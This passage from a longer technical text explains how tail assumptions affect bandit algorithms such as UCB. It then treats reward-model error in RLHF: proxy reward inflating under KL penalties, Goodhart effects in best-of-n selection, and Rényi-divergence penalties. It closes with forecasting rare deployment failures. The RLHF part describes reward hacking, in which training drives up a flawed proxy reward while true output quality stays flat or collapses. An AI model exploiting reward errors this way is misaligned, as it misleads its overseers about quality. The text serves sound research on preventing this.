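In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner picks one of K options in each of T rounds and receives a reward drawn from that option's unknown distribution. A loss counts as a negative reward. A clinical trial that assigns each new patient to one of several treatments is an example. A training algorithm usually chooses a model after the data are collected, but a bandit learner has to choose while collecting data, and its choices determine which data it gets.

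Let μ₁ be the mean reward of the best option, and let the gap Δ of a worse option be μ₁ minus its own mean reward. The learner's regret after T rounds is the sum, over the worse options, of Δ times the number of rounds in which it chose that option. If the learner tries each option only a few times, it may settle on the wrong one, but every extra trial of a worse option adds Δ to its regret.

### The UCB algorithm

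The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm handles this trade-off by adding an error bar to each average. In round t, the learner picks the option with the largest value of

X̄ + √(8σ² ln t/s),

where s is the number of times it has tried the option and X̄ is the average reward from those trials. The second term is the sub-Gaussian error bar with δ = t⁻⁴. An option can therefore have a high index because it has paid well or because the learner has rarely tried it. The tail assumption is part of the algorithm here, so a wrong assumption changes what the learner does and which data it sees.

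To see why worse options get few trials, suppose that in round t the learner picks an option with gap Δ. At least one of these statements must then be true:

- the best option's average is below its mean by more than its error bar;
- the worse option's average is above its mean by more than its error bar;
- the worse option's error bar is wider than Δ/2.

If all three were false, the worse option's index would be at most μ₁ and the best option's would be above μ₁. The number of trials s depends on earlier rewards, so the proof applies a union bound over all values of s up to t. Each of the first two statements then has probability at most t · t⁻⁴ = t⁻³, which adds only a few rounds in total, however large T is. The third is false once s reaches 32σ² ln t/Δ². The learner therefore tries the worse option at most about

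32σ² ln T/Δ²

times on average, which costs a regret of 32σ² ln T/Δ. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, give this as a special case of a bound for any limit on the MGF.

The formula grows without limit as Δ shrinks, but an option with a tiny gap adds little regret even if the learner picks it every time. *Online Learning* (2019) combines these two facts into a bound of order √(KT ln T) that holds for every set of gaps. According to the same textbook, the learner has to know the sub-Gaussian parameter.

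### What a sub-exponential error bar changes

For sub-exponential rewards with parameters (ν, b), the error bar at δ = t⁻⁴ is the larger of √(8ν² ln t/s) and 8b ln t/s. Both have to fall to Δ/2 before the learner stops choosing the worse option, so the number of trials is about

the larger of 32ν² ln T/Δ² and 16b ln T/Δ.

Both terms contain ln T, so the linear term is just as important in longer runs. It determines the trial count when the gap Δ is above 2ν²/b, and the regret from an option is then 16b ln T, whatever its gap. For smaller gaps, the learner needs as many trials as with sub-Gaussian rewards of variance proxy ν². In a lemma from *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018), an extra error-bar term proportional to 1/s likewise adds an amount to the regret that does not depend on the gap.

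For exponential rewards with mean 1 and a gap of 0.5, the parameters ν² = 2 and b = 2 lead to 256 ln T trials, while ν² = 1.21 and b = 4, which are also valid, lead to 155 ln T. The linear term is smaller than the quadratic one in both cases, but it has a large effect in the first few rounds, when s is 1 or 2 and the linear error bar is much wider than the square-root one.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

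If the learner knows only that the variance is at most v, the sample average does not give a tight enough confidence bound. Chebyshev's error bar is √(v/(sδ)). Even with δ as large as 1/t, this is √(vt/s), which is at least √v because s is never more than t. If the gap is smaller than √v, the error bar never falls below it, and the learner would keep exploring forever.

Bubeck and colleagues replace the average with an estimator whose error bar grows only like √(ln(1/δ)), such as median-of-means, Catoni's estimator or a truncated average that drops very large rewards. Regret then grows like v ln T/Δ for each worse option, the same form as for sub-Gaussian rewards, although the only assumption is a finite variance. If the variance is infinite but E|X − μ|^(1+ε) is at most v for some ε between 0 and 1, the number of trials of a worse option is, up to constants,

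v^(1/ε) · ln T/Δ^((1+ε)/ε).

The growth in T is still logarithmic, but small gaps become more expensive, just as narrow error bars do when estimating a single mean. (The constants that Bubeck and colleagues state for these bounds are too small. Their proof needs the error bar to fall to half the gap, but only makes it fall below the gap. Correcting this does not change the rates.)

Bubeck and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the worse exponent, using two options that each pay either nothing or one large amount. For ε = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, one option pays 25 with probability 0.8% and the other with probability 0.4%. Telling them apart takes about 810 ln T trials of the worse option, whereas 200 ln T is enough for normal rewards with variance 1 and the same gap.

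The truncated average needs constant memory, but it truncates rewards based on their distance from zero, so adding the same constant to every reward can change the learner's choices. To use Catoni's estimator, the learner has to store every reward and first try each option at least 8 ln t times.

### Why tightly tuned algorithms have heavy-tailed regret

The constant 32 above comes from a simple proof and a cautious δ. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed that for normal rewards with known variance σ², any algorithm that does reasonably well on every such problem must try a worse option at least about 2σ² ln T/Δ² times on average. UCB achieves this minimum if δ is about 1/t, which makes the error bar √(2σ² ln t/s).

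Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, show that every algorithm that reaches this minimum has a dangerous regret distribution. For normal rewards, and for most other continuous families with light lower tails, the probability that regret exceeds x behaves like

P(R(T) > x) ≈ 1/x

for x between a small power of T and a fixed fraction of T. The sign ≈ means that the ratio of the logarithms tends to 1. This is a power-law tail with exponent 1, cut off at the largest possible regret.

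With normal rewards, a short calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the first m trials of the best option have an average of z, which is below the mean μ₂ of the second-best option. The learner will not return to the best option before round x if z + √(2σ² ln x/m) is at most μ₂, that is, if

m(μ₂ − z)²/(2σ²) ≥ ln x.

An average as low as z has a probability of about exp(−m(μ₁ − z)²/(2σ²)). With the smallest m that satisfies the condition, this equals x raised to the power −((μ₁ − z)/(μ₂ − z))². As z decreases, the ratio (μ₁ − z)/(μ₂ − z) approaches 1 and the probability approaches 1/x. The most likely cause of a very large regret is a few very low early rewards from the best option. The learner then avoids that option, so it collects no data to correct its estimate.

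If the learner overrates a worse option, it keeps choosing that option, and the option's average soon falls to its true mean. The mistake lasts x rounds only if the average stays too high over x trials, which has a probability exponentially small in x. Fan and Glynn confirm this by proving that, in runs with large regret, the averages of the worse options are close to their true means.

These runs are hard to see in the average regret, which grows like ln T. But the average squared regret grows almost as fast as T, so the standard deviation of the regret can be far larger than its mean. After a million rounds, ln T is about 14 and √T is 1,000.

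Yes-or-no rewards are less dangerous because an early average cannot fall below 0. If the two best options succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, the tail of the regret falls like x^(−1.36). *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the upper bound to rewards with a known range or a known limit on a moment above the first. Optimal algorithms for these classes have regret tails no heavier than 1/x, so heavy-tailed rewards do not by themselves make the regret tail worse if the learner has the correct limit.

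### When the assumed tail is wrong

A tail of 1/x is the heaviest that allows average regret to grow logarithmically, so a tightly tuned algorithm cannot tolerate an underestimated variance. Suppose the algorithm assumes normal rewards with variance σ², but the true variance is σ₀². The early averages then have probability exp(−m(μ₁ − z)²/(2σ₀²)), while the error bar still uses σ², so the same calculation gives a tail of x^(−σ²/σ₀²). If σ₀² is larger than σ², the average regret grows at least about as fast as T^(1−σ²/σ₀²).

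| True rewards, when the algorithm assumes independent normal rewards with variance 1 | Probability that regret exceeds x | Growth of average regret |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 1/x | ln T |
| Normal, variance 1.1 | x^(−0.91) | at least about T^0.09 |
| Normal, variance 2 | x^(−0.5) | at least about T^0.5 |
| Normal, variance 1, correlation 0.3 between successive rewards of an option | x^(−0.54) or heavier | at least about T^0.46 |
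| Minus an exponential loss with variance 1 | slower than any power of x | faster than T^(1−a) for every a > 0 |

The first four rows follow from Fan and Glynn's results for these cases. In their simulations with normal rewards, the measured exponents settle near the predicted ones for variances from 1 to 4. They stress that even a slight error in the assumed variance turns logarithmic growth into polynomial growth. A variance twice the assumed one matters from the start, but the effect of a slight error can be very slow to appear. Ignoring constants, T^0.09 does not overtake ln T until T is above 10¹⁷.

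The last row follows from their general formula, which compares the actual probability of a low average with the probability the algorithm assumes. For an exponential loss, the true exponent grows in proportion to the size of the loss and the assumed one grows in proportion to its square, so their ratio falls to zero. Suppose the best option has an exponential loss with mean 1 and the other option always has a loss of 1.5. If the learner's first trial of the best option produces a loss above 6.8, its index stays below −1.5 for a million rounds. This happens in about one run in 900 and causes a regret of 500,000. Such runs add about 580 to the average regret, whereas the formula for normal rewards predicts 55 in total. If the losses were normal with the same mean and variance, the probability of a first loss that large would be about four in a billion.

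The linear term of the sub-exponential error bar prevents this failure. With ν² = 2, b = 2 and δ = 1/t, the error bar after one trial is 4 ln t, so after a loss of 6.8 the learner tries the best option again within the first ten rounds. But ν² is twice the variance, which doubles the long-run number of trials of the worse option from about 110 to about 220 in a million rounds.

### The cost of a safety margin

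Fan and Glynn fix this by multiplying ln t in the error bar by a factor r above 1, which is the same as setting δ to about t^(−r). If the assumed family is right, the probability that the regret exceeds x then falls like x^(−r) or faster. For an algorithm built for normal rewards with variance σ², the average regret stays logarithmic for every sub-Gaussian reward with a variance proxy of up to rσ². The change makes the average regret r times as large. Fan and Glynn also prove that this factor is the smallest possible for any algorithm with a tail of x^(−r) on every problem in its class.

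UCB with δ = t⁻⁴ has r = 4, so it tolerates a true variance four times the assumed one, but its average regret is four times the theoretical minimum. The fragility is therefore mainly a problem for algorithms tuned to reach that minimum. In simulations with correlated normal rewards, a suitable r also made the tail of the regret distribution lighter than 1/x, although Fan and Glynn have no proof for that case.

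A larger r does not help with exponential losses, because r multiplies the tail exponent, which is zero in that case. The learner needs an error bar of a different shape, such as the sub-exponential one.

### When the scale of the rewards is unknown

Every index so far contains constants that the learner must know (σ², ν and b, or v). Several papers from 2026 study the case where the learner doesn't know them. Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026), in *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, explain that no algorithm can achieve logarithmic average regret on all sub-exponential problems without knowing the scale, or on all problems with bounded rewards without knowing the range. As with tests of a tail, the sample may lack a rare, enormous reward that would make an apparently poor option the best one.

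An error bar built only from the observed rewards can lead a learner to abandon the better option after a single trial. Gupta and colleagues consider one option that always gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 2/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 2. They compute each option's index using only distributions over the rewards seen so far. If the first trial of the better option gives 0, its index is 0, and the learner never tries it again. For small p, this happens in almost every run.

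Their remedy is forced exploration. In round t, the learner tries any option that has had fewer than g(t) trials, where g grows faster than ln t, and otherwise follows its index. On every sub-exponential problem, the average regret is then at most g(T) times the sum of the gaps, plus a constant that depends on the problem. Since g may grow only slightly faster than ln t, the regret can be arbitrarily close to logarithmic. The probability that the regret exceeds x also falls faster than any power of 1/x, which Fan and Glynn's factor r cannot achieve. However, the constant can be large when rare rewards matter, and the learner cannot compute it.

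Regret guarantees are weaker when rewards are heavy-tailed and the learner does not know their scale. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) assumes a finite second moment of unknown size and proves a tradeoff between the regret bound for the worst problem and the bound for each fixed problem. If the first grows like F(T) and the second like D(T), then D · F² must be at least of order T². An algorithm with the usual √T bound for the worst problem therefore cannot have a better than linear bound for fixed problems. When the two bounds are equal, both are at least of order T^(2/3), which for a million rounds is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. The paper's algorithm achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, by trying every option on a fixed schedule and then committing to the one with the highest median-of-means.

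Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, show that an algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret if it knows two constants, *a* and q, that limit how much of the best option's mean can be hidden in rare rewards. After about 1/p trials of an option, the learner has probably seen few or none of the rewards in any given set with total probability p. For every such set with p up to q, the part of the mean that the learner misses by not seeing those rewards must be at most *a* times the standard error of an average of 1/p draws from the remaining rewards. Only the best option has to satisfy this condition, because only a hidden advantage of the best option can mislead the learner for long. Exploration then adds regret of order ln T/q for each worse option. Conversely, an algorithm that keeps to a fixed limit of this kind on exploration has polynomial regret whenever the best option violates the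 corresponding condition.

Pareto rewards with exponent 3 meet the condition with moderate constants. An option that pays a million once in 10,000 trials and nothing otherwise can meet it only if q is below 0.0001, whatever the value of *a*, because otherwise the remaining rewards are all zero and have no spread. With q that small, any algorithm that covers all such options must allow at least about 10,000 · ln T trials of a worse option, or about 138,000 in a million rounds. Do and Nguyen's guarantee is much looser because it multiplies the usual σ²/Δ² term by at least 16 million.

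## Errors in the reward model used to train a language model

In a bandit problem, the rewards are noisy but correct on average. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, the reward itself can be wrong. People compare pairs of outputs and say which is better. A reward model learns from these choices to give any output a score, and training then changes the language model so that its outputs score higher. The reward model learns from only a small share of the text that a language model can write, so it overrates some outputs. To limit the damage, the usual training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

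average reward − β · KL(trained model‖starting model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

The reward model's score, or proxy reward, is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the model's error. Higher rewards are better, so the dangerous tail of X is the upper one. The question is how much errors can raise the average proxy reward at a given KL divergence, and how the true value changes as they do.

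### What a small KL divergence allows

The change-of-measure inequality implies that training can raise the average of a sub-Gaussian reward by at most √(2σ²·KL), but a heavy-tailed reward has no such limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both facts by other methods and works out what they imply for RLHF.

Their construction for the heavy-tailed case is the same kind of mixture as in the section on training loss. It raises the share of outputs with a reward above a threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. Since the favoured outputs have rewards of at least t, the average rises by about c or more, whatever t is. The KL divergence is approximately

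(c/t) · ln((c/t)/P(U > t)).

If the reward U is heavy-tailed, −ln P(U > t) grows more slowly than t, so the ratio −ln P(U > t)/t tends to zero as t grows. The ratio tends to a positive constant for an exponential tail and grows without limit for a normal tail.

If the error is the Pareto variable with exponent 3 and c = 10, the average error above t is 1.5t, so the rise is close to 15.

| Threshold t | New share of outputs above t | Rise in average error | KL divergence, in nats | Largest rise for a normal error of the same variance |
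|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 100,000,000 | one in ten million | 15 | 0.000004 | 0.002 |

If the true value V is normal with variance 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats can change its average by at most 0.2, whether or not V is related to the error. The average proxy reward therefore rises by about 15 while the outputs are about as good as before.

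This argument concerns distributions of rewards, but a language model chooses tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time. Kwa and colleagues show that the result still holds. Appending a token has only one possible outcome, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so suitable next-token probabilities can produce any reweighting of finished texts. If the reweighting depends only on the reward, the KL divergence between the original and reweighted distributions of texts equals the KL divergence between the corresponding distributions of rewards.

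The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training finds them. The texts that carry the reward in the second row of the table have a total probability of 10⁻¹² under the starting model, so training would have to find them by some means other than plain sampling. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow during training, in which case the true value may grow too. They expect worse results when the trainer caps the divergence or adjusts β to keep it near a target. Once the average reward is large, increasingly extreme overrating of a few outputs can keep it large while the quality of the rest declines.

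A language model with a limited output length can also write only finitely many texts, so its reward is capped and never heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The cap helps only if β is large enough. Suppose the Pareto error is capped at 10,000. A model that produces only texts at the cap has a divergence of ln(10¹²), or 27.6 nats, from the starting model, so the objective is higher for it than for the starting model at every β below about 360. For a normal error with the same variance, β = 1 limits the rise in average error to 0.75.

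### When light-tailed errors are harmless

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the best model under the KL penalty grows without limit as β falls to zero. A weaker penalty then produces better outputs, even though the reward model is imperfect.

As stated, the theorem covers every light-tailed error, but it fails for exponential ones. Let the learned reward be U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The best model under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies the probability of each output by exp(U/β) and rescales. If V is standard normal and X is an independent exponential variable with mean 1, this raises the average true value by 1/β and the average error by 1/(β − 1). As β falls towards 1, the error grows without limit while the true value gains at most 1. Below β = 1, no best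 model exists. At a KL divergence of 7.1 nats from the original model, the true value has gained 0.9 and the error 9. If the error were normal with variance 1, each would have gained 2.7 at the same divergence.

The theorem holds if the MGFs of V and X are finite for every λ, as they are for sub-Gaussian variables. A sub-exponential error is therefore not enough to guarantee that the KL penalty is safe, although it keeps the proxy reward bounded at any fixed divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove another theorem for a simpler model of optimisation, which keeps only outputs with a proxy reward above a threshold. If X is independent of V, V has no upper limit, and the tail of X falls faster than every exponential, the average true value of the selected outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises. The condition on the tail of X rules out exponential errors.

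Independence is the weaker assumption in practice. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal, and X is normal with variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V and is light-tailed. However, a proxy reward of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large error than from an output with a true value of 10. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs tends to 1, the top of the range where errors occur. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but either way the true value stays bounded while the proxy reward does not.)

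Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023 that when RLHF optimises a small reward model for long enough, the true reward starts to fall. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested had light tails. By their theorem, the true reward should not fall in this way when tails are light and errors are independent of the true reward. Dependence may therefore explain the fall, and they suspect that outputs with large errors also tend to have features that make them worse.

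### Goodhart's law and the tail of the error

With heavy-tailed errors, selecting outputs above a threshold fails even if the error X and the true value V are independent. Kwa and colleagues prove that if X belongs to the heavy-tailed class that actuaries call subexponential, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the selected outputs falls back to the average over all outputs as the threshold rises. This is another case of the single big jump, with the error as the big term. For a standard normal V and the Pareto error with exponent 3, the average true value of the selected outputs is 0.31 at a threshold of 10 and 0.03 at a threshold of 100. With a normal error of the same mean and variance, it would be about 5 and 56, though outputs above these thresholds would be vastly rarer.

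El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same sum of true value and error without reference to any training method. They measure the correlation between proxy and true value among the top-scoring outputs, and find that it depends on the tail of the error:

- If both variables are normal, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.
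- If the true value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation reaches exactly zero and the average true value levels off. With a mean error of 0.1, it stays at 0.90 however strict the selection.
- If the true value is uniform and the error follows a power law, the correlation becomes negative. The average true value first rises with stricter selection and then falls.
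- If both follow power laws, the heavier tail wins. The correlation tends to 1 when the true value has the heavier tail.

The last case shows that heavy-tailed rewards are not always harmful. A reward can have a heavy tail because a few outputs are extremely good, and strict selection then finds those outputs.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also report numerical results for log-normal errors, in which the true value rises, falls and rises again. Any second rise must eventually end, because the log-normal distribution is subexponential and the theorem on thresholds applies.

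El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the power-law case to derive a rule of thumb for how strict selection can be before it lowers the true value of what is kept. They warn against keeping fewer than the top 49% of outputs when the overall correlation between proxy and true value is 0.9, and fewer than the top 14% when it is 0.99. These limits are too cautious in at least some cases. Suppose the true value is uniform, the error is a rescaled Pareto variable with exponent 3, and the overall correlation is 0.9. When outputs are ranked by the proxy, the average true value is 0.74 among the top half and peaks at 0.89 among the top 12%. Stricter selection lowers the average to 0.77 among the top 1% and 0.65 among the top 0.1%. Still, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 would look excellent on almost any validation test, and in this example keeping the top one in a thousand outputs would give a worse result than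 keeping the top one in eight.

If the error can depend on the true value, selection can give far worse results than no selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but its power-law tail is heavier for worse outputs. As selection becomes stricter in this case, the average true value of the selected outputs falls without limit.

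*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines how the error's dependence on true value affects selection. If proxy and true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, the average true value rises in proportion to the threshold, so the proxy remains useful at any level of selection. The paper calls this case "benign" because the average true value keeps rising even though the correlation among the selected outputs goes to zero. In a second case, true value is exponential with mean 1, and low true values occur with large errors so that the error follows a power law overall. Strict selection then drives the average true value to zero, its minimum, and a lighter power-law tail makes it fall faster. For an error with scale 1 and a threshold of 100, the average true value is about 10⁻⁴ if the exponent is 2 and 10⁻⁶ if the exponent is 3. The damage therefore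 depends on how the error relates to true value as well as on the error's tail, and this relationship can reverse the usual ranking of tails.

### Measured tails of reward models

Nobody can observe a reward model's error directly, because that would require knowing the true value. Kwa and colleagues instead measured the tail of the proxy reward, which is the sum of the true value and the error, and argued that it would be unusual for a light-tailed sum to have heavy-tailed parts. They tested a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one, Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

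The small model's rewards on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's rewards on the Llama texts. For the Llama texts, the Q–Q plot against an exponential distribution bent downwards and the Hill plot never settled, whereas it should settle for a power law. Starling's rewards on random tokens were harder to interpret, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution, an outlier on the exponential Q–Q plot, and a Hill plot that fluctuated around 0.20. The Llama texts are the more relevant sample because RLHF starts from a trained language model, not random tokens.

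Later measurements support the same conclusion. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, drew 5,000 completions from each of several partial answers and scored them with the newer reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. The middle of the score distribution was often irregular, but the upper tail closely matched that of a normal distribution.

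Samples of this size cannot reach the region that matters for the theorem, because the construction in the table uses outputs with probabilities of 10⁻¹² or less. The measurements make heavy tails less plausible within the range of ordinary sampling, but they do not show whether the far tail is heavy.

Estimates can also make a tail look heavier than it is. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted tails to a toxicity classifier's scores for the outputs of four language models, with 30,000 prompts for each model. The fitted tail index, which is the reciprocal of the power-law exponent, was between 0.9 and 1.2, suggesting an infinite variance. But the scores are probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1 and their variance must be finite. After Zhou transformed them to an unbounded scale, the index was between −0.18 and 0, which indicates a light tail. In a pilot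 with 2,000 prompts, one model's index rose by 0.28 when Zhou added noise to its inputs, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculated that detecting a difference of 0.10 in the index between two models requires at least 31,400 prompts per model if the fit uses the top 5% of scores.

### Normal rewards that still mislead

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that a reward model can mislead a search even with light tails. They study best-of-n sampling on mathematics and programming problems, where a language model writes n answers and the user keeps the one with the highest reward. Six recent reward models scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher rewards on average, but the rewards of incorrect answers often had a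 larger variance.

If rewards are normal within each group, the highest of many incorrect rewards eventually overtakes the highest of the correct ones. Write m for the difference between the two average rewards and d for the amount by which the standard deviation of incorrect answers exceeds that of correct ones. The two highest rewards are level at about

n = exp(m²/(2d²)).

In this example, correct answers score 1 higher on average than incorrect ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. Beyond the crossover, a larger n makes the selected answer less likely to be correct. The crossover comes at about 270,000 answers if the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.2, at 260 if it is 1.3, and at 7 if it is 1.5. The errors are all normal with mean zero, but their spread depends on whether the answer is correct, so the independence assumption fails.

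Yano and colleagues use the formula to decide when to stop sampling. Without an answer key, their method fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the rewards and treats the component with the higher mean as the correct answers. On the datasets where accuracy fell as n increased for one reward model, the method beat ordinary best-of-n sampling and used fewer answers. This way of identifying correct answers can fail, since incorrect answers had the higher average reward in 11% of the cases they measured.

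### Rényi divergence in place of KL

The KL divergence lets heavy-tailed rewards through because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between the trained model and the starting model. If an output becomes a billion times more likely but remains rare, it adds little to that average. Rényi divergence of order q > 1 averages a power of the ratio L instead:

D_q = ln E[L^q]/(q − 1),

where E is the average over outputs of the starting model. D_q approaches the KL divergence as q falls to 1, and it never decreases as q grows. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), with the χ² divergence from the section on training loss.

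In the table above, moving 0.1% of the probability above 10,000 gives a KL divergence of 0.02 nats but an order-2 divergence of 13.8 nats. At higher thresholds in the table, the KL divergence falls while the order-2 divergence rises, reaching 18.4 nats at a threshold of a million. The variance inequality given earlier, √(v·χ²), implies that no change of model can raise the average of the Pareto error by more than 0.12 if the order-2 divergence is at most 0.02 nats.

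Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, develop this idea for sub-Weibull rewards. Let C be the smallest K for which E[exp((|U − μ|/K)^θ)] is at most 2, where μ is the average reward of the starting model. Then every trained model satisfies

rise in average reward ≤ C · (2^(1/θ) · (D_q + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where c depends only on q and θ. Since their proof cannot use the MGF, which is infinite for θ below 1, it replaces the change-of-measure inequality with one in which the logarithm of the probability ratio appears to the power 1/θ. At a fixed Rényi divergence, the proxy reward can no longer grow without limit.

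The bound describes how inflation grows at large divergences but is useless at small ones, because the constants c and 2 remain when the divergence is zero. For θ = 1/2 and order 2, c is about 9.1, so the bound permits a rise of 335·C for a model that has not changed. The limit from the variance inequality goes to zero with the divergence but grows exponentially at large divergences. For a Weibull reward with θ = 1/2, it is the smaller of the two limits until the order-2 divergence reaches about 16 nats.

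Zhang and colleagues also derive the best model under a Rényi constraint. It drops every output whose reward U is below some threshold s and multiplies the probability of each remaining output by a constant times (U − s)^(1/(q−1)). At order 2, this multiplier is proportional to U − s, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially with U. Extreme rewards have less influence under the Rényi constraint because the multiplier grows as a power of U − s. Zhang and colleagues attribute this protection to truncation, but truncation removes only outputs with low rewards.

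Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because it can make no output more than n times as likely as it was under the starting model. Zhang and colleagues show that its Rényi divergence from that model is at most ln n for every order. The average proxy reward therefore grows at most like (ln n)^(1/θ) when rewards are sub-Weibull with shape θ. For Weibull rewards with θ = 1/2 and mean 2, the best of 100 samples averages 28.5 and the best of 10,000 averages 97. Pareto rewards are not sub-Weibull, and their best-of-n average grows faster, like n^(1/3) for exponent 3.

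One of their examples, applied to outputs, shows that a KL limit fails to control even these Weibull rewards. Suppose a model returns the best of n outputs with probability 1/ln n and a random output otherwise. Its KL divergence from the starting model stays below 1 nat for every n, but its average reward rises by 5.8 at n = 100 and by 15 at n = 1,000,000. The reward grows without bound, though much more slowly than in the Pareto case. The order-2 divergence also grows with n, reaching 7.9 nats at n = 1,000,000.

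All these limits apply to the proxy reward and don't determine whether the true value improves. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, the output with the highest proxy reward among a very large number of outputs has a reward that is mostly error, and its true value is close to that of a random output.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose a selection rule for each prompt by estimating a tail index with the Hill estimator. They use something close to best-of-n when the tail is light and a more cautious rule when it is heavy. But they scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many outputs have rewards near the maximum. Such tails are nearly the opposite of those in this section, where enormous rewards are rare, so their advice does not apply here.

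### Training experiments with Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalties on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. A reward model with 0.5 billion parameters provided the proxy reward, and a stronger reward model, not used in training, stood in for the true value. They trained for up to 1,500 steps with penalties of order 1 (the KL divergence) to 10, all with β = 1, and evaluated the results on 128 held-out prompts.

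Ordinary reward models look light-tailed, so the researchers made the tail heavier by raising the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs. A sub-Gaussian reward becomes sub-Weibull with θ = 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5, respectively.

With the KL penalty and any of the three powers, the proxy reward kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off. A further experiment left the ranking of outputs unprotected and added heavy-tailed Weibull noise to the rewards. Orders 2 to 10 again gave stable results, but there was no KL run for comparison.

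The fixed β makes the comparison harder to interpret. For the same change of model, the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence, so β = 1 restrains the model more at higher orders. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented some of the collapse. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) avoids this problem by tuning the strength of each penalty separately. Across five environments with flawed rewards, penalizing the χ² divergence, which corresponds to order 2, often gave a higher true reward than penalizing the KL divergence.

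Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues (2024) and Zhang and colleagues (2026) also ran automated searches for text that reward models score too highly. The gains were negligible in the 2024 search but large enough in the 2026 search that the proxy reward diverged from an independent score under a KL penalty.

A trainer can also remove the heavy tail before training by clipping or transforming the reward. This is safe when the extreme rewards are errors, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it introduces a new error when they are real. Their example is an agent that trades shares, where returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping its rewards would remove its incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

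## Forecasting the worst failures at deployment scale

An average loss can be low even if one input in a million causes a disaster. Developers often test a language model on hundreds or thousands of inputs, and users then send it billions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events nobody observed during development are therefore likely to become prominent after release. To prepare for such failures, a tester needs to estimate the largest loss among n inputs, which depends on the tail far more than the average does.

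### How the largest loss grows

Let Mₙ be the largest of n losses with mean zero. For any λ above 0, exp(λMₙ) is one of the n numbers exp(λXᵢ), so it is at most their sum. The exponential of an average is also at most the average of the exponentials, so

exp(λE[Mₙ]) ≤ E[exp(λMₙ)] ≤ n · E[exp(λX)].

If the losses are sub-Gaussian, taking logarithms gives a bound of ln n/λ + λσ²/2 on E[Mₙ]. The best λ is √(2 ln n)/σ, and the bound becomes

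E[Mₙ] ≤ σ√(2 ln n).

For sub-exponential losses, λ cannot exceed 1/b. At that limit the bound is b ln n + ν²/(2b), so the largest loss grows at most like b ln n. Unlike the bounds for an average, neither bound requires the losses to be independent.

A power-law loss has an infinite MGF, but the union bound still applies. If P(X > x) = x^(−α), the probability that any of n losses exceeds x is at most n · x^(−α). This bound is small only when x is well above n^(1/α), which is the typical size of the largest loss.

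| Number of losses | Sub-Gaussian, σ = 1 | Exponential tail, b = 1 | Power law, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 14 | 100 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.4 | 21 | 1,000 |

Going from a thousand losses to a billion multiplies the typical largest loss by about 1.7 if losses are Gaussian, 3 if they are exponential and 100 if they follow a power law with tail exponent 3. The largest power-law loss also varies much more from one deployment to the next. Among a million losses, the largest has a 5% chance of exceeding 270 under the power law and 17 under the exponential.

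### Fitting the tail instead of bounding it

These formulas need a value of σ, b or α from outside the sample. Extreme value theory instead uses the largest losses in the sample to estimate how larger ones would behave. Write S(x) for P(X > x). If the losses are independent, the probability that all n are at most x is

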